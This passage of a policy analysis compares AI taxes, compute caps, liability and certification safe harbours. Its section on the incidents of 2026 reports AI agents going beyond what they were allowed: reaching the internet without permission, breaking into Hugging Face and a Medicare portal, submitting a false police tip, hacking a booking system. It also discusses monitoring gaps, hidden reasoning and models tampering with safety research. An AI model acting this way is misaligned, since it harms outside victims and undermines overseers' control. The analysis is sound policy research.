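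A single tax rate for every sector generally doesn't work, because it can delay adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might do great harm to democracy while making money for social media companies, so those companies would adopt early under any uniform tax. Acemoglu and Lensman find that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it seemed safe enough could work better than leaving companies alone, and that combining the ban with a uniform tax would work better still.

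The argument supports slower deployment but has little bearing on capability growth, because in the model the technology improves at the same rate no matter how many sectors use it or how much tax they pay.

### Measurement, avoidance and free models

A capability-based tax requires a measure of capability. Calero considers using the computing power needed to answer a query, but calls this measure imperfect. Basing the tax on test scores would give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. A model might also score low overall and still be dangerous in one field, or become more capable after release when someone gives it better tools.

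Even tokens are hard to define. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes the objection that a government can't tax tokens if it can't say what counts as one. Developers decide how their models divide up text, so they could lower a per-token tax by putting more text into each token. If the tax covered the text a model writes while reasoning, developers would also have a reason to build models that reason without writing anything down, and those models would be harder to monitor.

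Falling prices create another problem for a fixed charge, as the newsletter The AI Daily Brief points out. A tax of $2 per million tokens is 20% of the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but 200% if the price falls to $1. A tax set as a percentage of revenue avoids this, although a company that sells AI as part of a larger package could claim that most of the revenue came from the other products.

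Open-weight models limit how high any tax on use can go. Suppose a company could run an open-weight model for $11.50 per million tokens, and it was as good as the strong model in the table. The company would switch to it if the tax exceeded $1.50, even though the harm is $5. Switching might even increase the risk, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The government could set the highest tax on models that are better than any open-weight alternative, but only until an open-weight model matched them.

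The House bill tries to close this gap. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deployed an open-weight model to reduce workforce costs would owe the tax. Tax inspectors would need to know why the company had adopted the model. Mowshowitz doubts that any government could find all the AI running on private computers or stop tax havens from selling untaxed services. He would rather tax training runs, which are fewer and easier to detect, at rates that rise steeply with the size of the run.

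### Who wants to tax AI, and why

Most of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 have little to do with safety. Casar and his co-sponsors, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, want to pay for public jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots because he thinks the tax system encourages companies to replace people with machines. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax.

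Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on data centers' energy use and spend the money on workers. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed reducing tax benefits for new data centers and adding an excise tax to help affected workers and communities, according to Gordon and Patel in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. Taxes on data centers can affect research as well as services to customers, so they might slow capability growth more directly than a tax on deployment. But they would also apply to specialized scientific systems that pose little risk.

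Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. A one-time tax wouldn't make any particular release less profitable, and the shares would give the public a financial interest in the companies' growth.

Economists have mostly focused on replacing revenue from wage taxes. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood discussed a token tax in 2025. In *The future of tax policy*, which draws on a later paper by the pair, Korinek says governments should distinguish final AI services from AI used as productive capital. He holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. A tax on final services alone would miss much of the business use that Calero's tax is meant to slow.

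Ramzanali notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. They would still owe a tax on revenue. A 3% tax on total revenue would have cost Anthropic about $510 million in the third quarter of 2026. A full year of the tax would roughly equal the largest fine the company could face for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But even if Anthropic passed on the whole tax, prices would rise by only about 3%, which would hardly affect how much AI customers used.

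Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what the taxes should achieve. A tax's purpose affects both its rate and its timing. A government that wants revenue needs people to keep using AI, and one that relies on the money for jobs programs may be reluctant to slow AI down. The House bill would raise its rate only after unemployment rises, whereas Calero wants governments to look for signs of displacement before it appears in the national figures.

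## The case for acting before release

A tax on releasing or using a model does not apply while the model stays inside the company that built it, even if the model is already dangerous or helping to build its successor. People who worry about losing control of AI therefore want governments to restrict training and research directly.

The basic reason to act before release, argues Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, is that developers need time before building each generation of AI to learn how to make it safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. If they move on too soon, they could permanently lose control. Carlsmith thinks a developer taking that risk should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear plants and airliners. He argues that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that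 the developer has met clear standards.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) repeatedly interfered with outside organizations' computers during testing and internal work. The most serious case began in May and June, while OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models began exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. One team saw this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant the behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation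 under way.

On 11 and 12 July, during tests of the models' hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for its internal messaging platform. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

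On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI sent that email to an address meant for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

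The Philadelphia case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had been selling since 2025. On 18 July it was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

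Anthropic's models had also hacked outside systems. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases from its cybersecurity tests, involving models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these were the only incidents. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search had missed this case.

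| Incident | Date in 2026 | Stage | Harm | Delay before the developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–12 July | Testing of an unreleased model | Intrusion into dozens of servers; some private data taken | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Internal training or testing | Non-public files read; no sign of access to patient records | 83 days |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | Internal test task, using a model already on sale | A false tip, marked as spam | 81 days |
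| Anthropic's fourth hacking case | January | Testing before release | Unauthorized access to an outside system | At least six months |

None of these incidents happened while a customer was using the model. There were many others. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October as "critical", although it had taken months to discover and disclose them. In their lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits also mention an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

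Most of the known harm was minor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the cases it covers, including forms that Claude should not have submitted, as much less severe than the hacking incidents. But OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", quarantined the model's weights, and delayed its largest training runs of the kind that had produced the behavior. Anthropic also paused some training, though neither company stopped developing new models (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

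The incidents are good evidence that a model can hurt outsiders before release, but weaker evidence for limiting how fast developers make models more capable. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already had, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the frontier. Isolating the tests better would have prevented more of the harm than capping computing power. The case for a cap depends on what more capable models might do in the same circumstances.

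### Keeping the best model inside

A developer may keep a powerful model mostly for internal use even without a tax on release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other work while offering it only to certain customers. A high enough tax could make such decisions more common.

Suppose a developer has ten identical data centers. Each one earns $100 million a quarter when it serves customers. If the developer used them for research instead, the first would add $190 million to its future profits, and each additional center would add $20 million less than the one before. The developer therefore uses five for research, because a sixth would add only $90 million. The government then charges $40 million a quarter for every center that serves customers. Serving customers now earns only $60 million per center, so the developer moves two more centers to research,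 which raises its research compute by 40%.

This happens because the charge in the example doesn't reduce the value of the research. Under a permanent 40% tax on all sales, research that paid off only through later sales would also lose 40% of its value, and the developer would go back to using five centers for research. The loophole is therefore largest when the developer expects the charge to be temporary, or when the charge applies to a dangerous model but not to the safer successor it could help build. It is also large if research has rewards besides sales, such as a higher share price.

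### Limiting the compute used for research

Calero would close the loophole by restricting research compute with three rules. Each company would have a hard cap on the total computing power it could use for research in a year. Below the cap, it would pay a tax that rose with its use, but only above a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance to train one very large model.

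He doesn't propose rates, so the numbers in this example of how the tax would work are invented. A unit of computing costs $1 million. The first 4,000 units are untaxed, the next 4,000 are taxed at 25%, and any further units are taxed at 100%. No company may use more than 12,000 units, whatever it is willing to pay. A company that uses 10,000 units pays $10 billion for the computing and $3 billion in tax. Each extra unit would cost it $2 million including tax, so it would drop its less promising experiments first.

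Calero would raise a company's cap if regulators approved its plan for managing faster progress safely. Safety research would then let the company do more capability research, giving it a commercial reason to do the safety work. Regulators would accept less of a slowdown in exchange for better safety.

Inspectors could estimate a company's research compute by subtracting what it uses to serve customers from all the compute it owns. But the company might label research as serving customers, or split itself into several firms to get several allowances. Some work is also hard to classify, such as using a model to generate training data. Calero would count any computing that the company controls and whose results help its research. He also concedes that company-level caps hold back only the leaders, so followers would catch up and more companies would have dangerous models at about the same time.

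The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* approaches the same problem from the other side, by specifying how much computing power must go to customers. The group, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, calls its proposals tentative. It offers the US government four options:

- **A pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training.
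- **Minimum shares.** Companies would use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities.
- **Older models for research.** Staff could use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- **A risk limit.** Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a maximum.

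Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to customers has nearly the opposite effect of a release tax, which discourages companies from serving customers. A government that adopted both would be taxing companies for something it had ordered them to do. Companies might resist the minimum share less, because they could keep earning money while research slowed. To keep customers' use from contributing to the research, the rule would bar companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from anyone else.

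Safety research is the obvious place to hide capability research because the two overlap. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the 25% safety share. A company that slipped capability research into it would do all the work and share the benefit with every competitor. The group still assumes the safety work would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. It would start the safety share at about 5% while auditors learned to enforce the rule.

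The rule on older models most directly addresses internal deployment. The public could use a new model months before the developer's own researchers could, which reverses the current order. The rule would be a small burden if AI turns out to be of limited help in research, and would slow progress most if AI is speeding research up dramatically. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. The group suggests exempting testing and safety work only if the exemptions do not make the rule too easy to evade.

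The group considers the risk limit the best option in principle, because companies could meet it by making their systems safer rather than slowing down. For example, a developer might choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people could read, or withdraw a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. As an illustration, the group suggests an average limit of 1% a month for each company. Three companies running independent risks at that level for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing the catastrophe. The group accepts this only because it estimates 75% for unrestricted development in the same example. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Risk estimates would also depend on judgment, so companies could lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company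 it disliked, whereas shares of computing power are a cruder measure but harder to abuse.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, relies on prohibition instead. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban on development would apply even if a developer kept its model private. But the effect would depend heavily on the list of traits, and as the article's title suggests, critics think existing systems already have them. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

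### Why a short pause may gain little

When a restriction on training ends, the overhang that has built up lets developers train a much better model for the same money. They may then advance faster than they would have without the restriction.

Calero argues that safety research is most useful when models are close to dangerous capabilities, because researchers can then study the real problem and have strong AI systems to help them. He calls this period a critical window. A pause that comes too early delays the window without lengthening it.

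In a simplified example, capability rises by one point a month from zero, and the critical window runs from 24 to 36 points. The table compares a six-month pause starting now with a slowdown that starts when the window opens.

| Policy | Window opens | Window closes | Time in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now, then normal speed | Month 30 | Month 42 | 12 months |
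| Six-month pause now, then 25% faster until developers have caught up | Month 25 | Month 36 | 11 months |
| Half speed from month 24 | Month 24 | Month 48 | 24 months |

After the pause in the third row, developers are still catching up when they enter the window, so they pass through the first part of it faster than usual and the government loses a month of the time it most wanted. Limiting developers to half speed inside the window doubles that time, but an overhang also builds up there. As it grows, breaking the limit becomes easier and a company or country gains more by doing so. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements, which could leave large numbers of chips idle and ready for use if the agreement collapsed.

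The table makes early pauses look worse than the evidence warrants. Nobody knows when the window begins, so a government that waits for it may miss it. The pause in the second row also gives everyone six more months to improve security and write laws, even if those months are less productive. Calero himself would consider a pause if there were no reliable signs of approaching danger, or if harm rose suddenly at some level of capability. He adds that a restriction lasting several years would reduce demand for chips, which would slow the growth of the overhang.

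Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether strict limits should begin at once, but they all wanted to start with a mild version so that officials could learn how to run it. They are confident about strict limits once AI can fully automate software engineering. But they say fixed shares of computing power gain most of the extra time at relatively low capability levels, which are the wrong levels if Calero is right. The government would need to tighten the shares as models improved.

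Foreign competition limits how long a slowdown could last. The group estimates that if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would take about a year to catch up. That is longer than the current lead of four to eight months because Chinese companies would no longer have new American models and algorithms to copy. Carlsmith also thinks national rules will achieve only so much without some restraint abroad, but he believes that even a limited or temporary slowdown could make a significant difference.

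### Whether liability reaches inside the laboratory

Defenders of liability can reply that these arguments count against a release tax but not against damages, which can follow harm at any stage. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) connects the growing interest in strict liability to the incidents. Under this rule, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face damages for the intrusion even if OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions. A release tax would not have applied to that model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

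Damages would also encourage the right precautions. A developer that expected to pay for break-ins would spend more on isolating its tests and would have a reason to stop an evaluation when an alert came in. A compute cap, by contrast, applies equally to careful and careless laboratories. Liability seems the better instrument for harm like that from the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim noticed and could value in money.

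The reply works less well for harm that victims do not notice. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, but the Philadelphia police knew nothing until Anthropic called, and the Australian agency learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. The evidence was in the developers' own logs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further hacking incidents and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. Ramakrishnan's worry about strict liability applies here, because such liability would give the company a reason to search less.

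A duty to disclose, with a heavy penalty for concealment, would help. If a hidden incident has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, a company saves money on average by hiding it unless getting caught costs more than five times as much as disclosing it. The White House's October order to disclose incidents does little about incidents that nobody has looked for. The AI Futures Project wants auditors inside the company to enforce its limits, and they could also find these incidents. Liability for internal use may therefore depend on some of the same oversight as rules that apply before release.

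Some harms are too small for the threat of damages to deter anyone, even when the victims know about them. A tip that a website filtered out as spam would lead to almost no damages, however worrying the behavior behind it. Other harms have no outside victim at first. For example, Anthropic examined for Mythos Preview the risk that a model used internally might alter the results of safety research. If that happened, the next model would be less safe, but nobody would have grounds to sue until it hurt someone.

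Liability works least well for irreversible harm. The threat of damages can deter a developer beforehand, but only if the developer expects to be around to pay them. The threat adds little when a model might end human control, because a company that believes in this danger already has every reason to stop, and one that doesn't won't fear the lawsuit. The AI Futures Project concludes that the risk has to be assessed before a developer takes it.

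Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to fill this gap, and the incidents of 2026 partly support him, since there were warnings and some were public. But courts are slow. In the AI Futures Project's example, unrestricted developers take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A lawsuit over an accident at the start of that period could easily still be awaiting trial when it ends.

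## The case for limiting developers' liability

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, also distrusts the courts, mainly because he fears their rulings would hold back American developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour, which protects developers from liability if they meet a stated standard.

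### Certification in exchange for protection

The framework has seven parts:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private organizations that write safety and security standards. Applicants must show technical and legal expertise, and independence from the AI industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these organizations, which certifies it if it meets the standards and audits it every year.
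3. A certified developer owes nothing in tort for harm that other people do by misusing its models.
4. The commission regularly audits the private organizations and decides whether to renew their licenses.
5. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. An organization can cancel the protection of a developer that stops complying.
7. The commission can revoke the license of an organization that was itself negligent, for example because it ignored violations. Every developer it certified then loses protection.

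Ball proposes certifying whole companies, partly because developers now change their models almost every week. Certifiers could then examine a company's research practices and the models it uses only internally, which a tax on release would not cover.

The protection covers only some of the harm a model might do.

| What happens | Can the victim sue a certified developer? |
|---|---|
| A customer uses the model to defraud strangers | No |
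| The same, but the developer was grossly negligent | Yes |
| A model escapes from an internal test and defrauds people | Yes |
| A customer's agent does harm that the customer never asked for | Probably, because the customer did not misuse it |
| The developer breaks a consumer protection or civil rights statute | Yes, under that statute |

Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI over the July intrusion. The fourth row would probably cause the most argument. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The man had not misused the agent, but a certified developer would have a strong incentive to claim that he had. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design covers this kind of harm and leaves deliberate misuse to existing law, so a legislature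 could adopt both proposals with little conflict.

Ball would accept weaker protection, which might end at $500 million of property damage or at a set number of deaths. Above that level, courts could either presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or give the developer no special treatment.

### Why Ball distrusts tort law

Ball expects tort law to cope reasonably well with most of the harm people do with AI, but he objects to making developers pay for their customers' misuse. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. Liability usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a company that sells something close to human intelligence could foresee almost anything people do.

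But a developer can do much more about misuse than a phone company can. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for customers who make them. Ball himself lists defending against misuse and monitoring users among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also accepts that if agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police could not keep up by pursuing each user. He wants developers to bear some of the cost of preventing misuse, and differs from Weil mainly over who should set the standard.

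If standards for AI are left to the courts, he writes, judges and juries with no particular expertise will probably write the first substantive ones, based on the peculiar facts of whichever cases reach them. Most tort cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so they set no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. The process is also expensive. Victims receive about half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for people injured by vaccines.

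Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic and sold mainly to Westerners. If a company that deployed Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, even if it had contributed little to the harm.

Ball worries most about delay. "In AI development, every month matters," he writes, and he argues that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month while China carries on. He agrees with many supporters of liability that it could slow AI development, but he considers that a drawback. The closest thing to an example so far is OpenAI's reported pause in training its most capable models after Florida asked a judge to restrict them. But Florida was seeking a court order, and damages would have to be enormous to interrupt research at a company with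 Anthropic's reserves.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, considers a more radical system. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, dividing the risk between the two companies. A developer might accept much more of the risk from a florist than from a hospital, and in return it would be shielded from tort claims. One reader objected that the main question is what a careless developer owes to an injured stranger who has no contract with it. Ball's contracts could include compensation for strangers, but the strangers would not take part in negotiating it.

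Ball doubts that either contracts or liability would do much about catastrophes. He writes that managers tend to ignore such extreme costs, and suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's might eventually help.

### When waiting costs lives

Liability can also make developers too cautious, because they pay for the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose that each month an AI system for hospitals would save 100 lives and cause ten deaths through its mistakes. It would be useful for two years, until a better system replaced it. Three more months of testing would halve the deaths it causes.

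Releasing the system now saves a net 2,160 lives over the two years. Testing it first saves fewer, 1,995, because patients go without it for three months. But if the developer earns $300 million a month from hospitals and pays $10 million for each death the system causes, it makes $4.8 billion by releasing now and $5.25 billion by testing first, so it tests first and 165 more people die than if it had released the system now.

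If a life is valued at $10 million, the system's benefit to patients is worth $1 billion a month. A developer that earned the full amount would release the system immediately. The example assumes that the benefits are much larger than the harm, which is plausible for a medical system with a known error rate but much less certain for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

Ball's safe harbour wouldn't change the developer's choice, because the deaths come from the system's own mistakes. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act might change it. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses an AI system to serve a client and the system makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents describing the system's design,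 abilities and limits. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct, and the professional would still owe the client the usual duty of care.

The RISE Act would require less of developers than Ball would, because they would have to disclose a system's weaknesses but nobody would have to certify it as safe. It relies on professionals to read the disclosures and decide when to trust the system. That is reasonable for a doctor checking a diagnosis, but it would not help bystanders hurt by an agent that no professional was supervising.

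### Support from politicians and developers

California came close to trying a version of Ball's idea. An early draft of its Senate Bill 813 would have let the state attorney general approve private certifiers. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

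Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, but the summary of the final version doesn't mention the protection from lawsuits that was supposed to make developers want certification. The law still provides for independent verification organizations, and by January 2028 a state agency must start setting up a system for choosing them.

OpenAI supported the final bill and a companion law on AI auditors, and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, fearing separate standards for California, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei also moved beyond voluntary schemes in June 2026, when he called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models and for the power to block or reverse unsafe releases. Two leading developers are therefore asking for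 more compulsion than Ball proposed. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would set up independent verification nationally, and Fathom (2026) welcomed it.

The industry has also limited its liability by lobbying to weaken bills before they pass. California's SB 53 lost liability provisions before it became law, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them.

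President Trump and many Republicans in Congress share Ball's concern about China. At the September hearing on rogue agents, most Republican members stressed the need to compete, Roll Call reported. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, disagreed with much of his party and asked for new liability rules.

But opposing new regulation is different from protecting developers against lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks have defended liability under current law as the better alternative to regulation, while Ball sees it as a serious threat to the industry. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 falls between these positions. Its three-year ban would apply to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.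 General tort law would probably survive the ban because it does not target AI, but a new state law imposing strict liability on frontier developers might not.

### Why liability bears hardest on open-weight models

Kahn lists three possible drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could restrict open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for any harm a law firm causes with its model might prefer to sell legal services itself, because it could then control how people used the model.

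Liability could endanger open-weight models even if it weren't strict. Ball argues that any liability rule would probably amount to strict liability for these models. A victim claiming negligence can always say that the developer should have kept the weights private and controlled who used the model. A court might still decide that the benefits of publication outweighed the risk, but the developer could not count on that.

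Developers of open-weight models also have more trouble passing the cost of liability on to users. If misuse does $2 of harm per million tokens, a company that sells access can add $2 to its price per million. But if strangers run 50 trillion tokens on downloaded copies, the developer could owe $100 million without having sold any tokens. It can't withdraw the model to limit its losses either, because the copies are on other people's computers.

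Some legal scholars see no injustice in this. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares special treatment for open models to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. He argues that someone who gives something away should still take care, even if the gift is generous and useful. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, proposes holding open and closed models to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine noncommercial research.

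The same standards would still affect open and closed developers differently, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor the computers where other people run it. Ball suggests that open-weight models could have their own certifiers and standards, but he acknowledges that their developers can't guarantee some safeguards, since anyone with the weights can often remove them cheaply. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, though he warned that this could change. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, whose company sells access to closed models, said in October 2026 that powerful open models would bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems".

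Altman's commercial interest is obvious. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. But the laboratories' positions differ. In July 2026 Nvidia organized an open letter against restricting open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it appeared, but Anthropic did not, according to Techdirt.

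Ball's argument about China is strongest for open-weight models. If American developers stop publishing weights because they fear lawsuits, people who want an open model can download a Chinese one. Its publisher may have no assets in the United States, so a victim who won in an American court could struggle to collect anything. The United States would lose influence over how open models work, and misuse might not fall. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as evidence of the limits of safeguards that developers control.

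### How much time a restriction can buy

Even without Chinese competitors, other developers eventually reproduce any capability that a frontier model has demonstrated. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, analyzes what this means for governments trying to keep dangerous capabilities from people they don't trust. A group has reason to acquire a capability if it is worth more to the group than it costs. Better chips, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge keep lowering the cost, so more groups find the capability worth acquiring. A control can fail without any change in policy if there come to be more groups than the government can watch.

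Sytsma's examples of controls are export restrictions on chips and rules on access to cloud computing, but liability that discourages developers from publishing weights could have a similar effect. It would make a capability more expensive to obtain for a while. If the restriction multiplies the cost by m, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the delay in years is roughly

log(m) ÷ log(r).

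Ball expected in 2025 that the cost of any given capability would fall about tenfold within a year. At that rate, a restriction that doubled the cost would delay users by less than four months, and one that raised it tenfold would delay them by a year. A restriction would not delay groups willing to pay the higher price immediately.

This supports Ball's view that nobody can permanently contain open models, but it is a poor argument for doing nothing in the meantime. Sytsma recommends using the time to build defenses against the harm itself, especially by controlling the other things an attacker needs. For example, someone with a model's instructions for making a virus still needs laboratory materials, which governments may be able to restrict long after the model has spread. Without such defenses, imposing liability would do little more than delay the harm by a few months.

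### Would certified developers take less care?

A safe harbour rewards a developer for meeting a standard but not for exceeding it. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million, would prevent $60 million of expected harm from misuse, and isn't in the certifier's standard. Under strict liability, the developer would adopt it to save $60 million in expected damages. With the safe harbour, the developer wouldn't owe those damages anyway, so it wouldn't spend the $20 million.

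Under negligence, whether the developer takes the precaution depends on what it thinks a court would require. If it sees an even chance that a court would count the precaution as part of reasonable care, leaving it out exposes the developer to an expected $30 million in damages, so it would spend the $20 million. The uncertainty that Ball wants to remove can therefore make developers more careful. It can also lead them to waste money on useless precautions that their lawyers think a court might demand.

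The safe harbour might still make a developer safer than it would be under current law. Ball wants certifiers to demand more care than courts do, and to check for it every year, before anyone is hurt. If few victims win in court, an annual audit could be the stronger incentive. But a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits has little reason to seek protection from them, so a voluntary scheme works only if developers outside it still fear tort liability.

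Certifiers would also compete for customers, and the easiest way to attract developers might be to set weaker requirements. Ball would discourage this by removing protection from all of a certifier's customers if the certifier is negligent. For example, a lenient certifier might save a developer $10 million a year but be five percentage points more likely than a stricter one to lose its license in any year. The developer should then choose the stricter certifier if losing protection would cost it more than $200 million.

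The threat to revoke a certifier's license becomes less believable as the certifier grows. If one organization certified most of the frontier developers, revoking its license would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate. Certifiers would also need staff who understood frontier AI, many of whom would have worked for the developers or own their shares. Ball suggests making staff sell such investments and limiting how many of a certifier's employees can come from the industry.

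The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It points to a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. With a safe harbour, a poor audit would do more harm, because victims of misuse would also lose their claim against the developer. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person might be anonymous or penniless.

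### Replies to the argument about China

American law can govern the use of foreign models in America even when it can't reach their developers. A court could hold an American business liable for what its AI agent did, wherever the underlying model came from. If the developer were beyond the court's reach, the business would have nobody to share the cost with, which might lead some customers to pay more for an American model. The EU's new product liability rules go further by letting victims claim against the importer when a manufacturer is outside the EU. Neither approach would stop a criminal from downloading a model and running it at home.

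Delay also hurts the American lead less if it affects only releases. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, so losing a month of research would use up an eighth to a quarter of it. A later release would also delay Chinese companies that copy American models. The American developer would still be using its model internally, so it might lose customers to a Chinese competitor without losing any of its lead in capability.

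Accidents can also delay a country's AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some training after the incidents of 2026, even though those incidents did little lasting damage. Executives at both companies have privately begun to plan for the public and political backlash that would follow a catastrophe, according to an Axios report that Kahn cites. If that backlash led Congress to ban new training runs, American developers could lose far more time than a month of tests would take.

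## How far capability growth depends on income from released models

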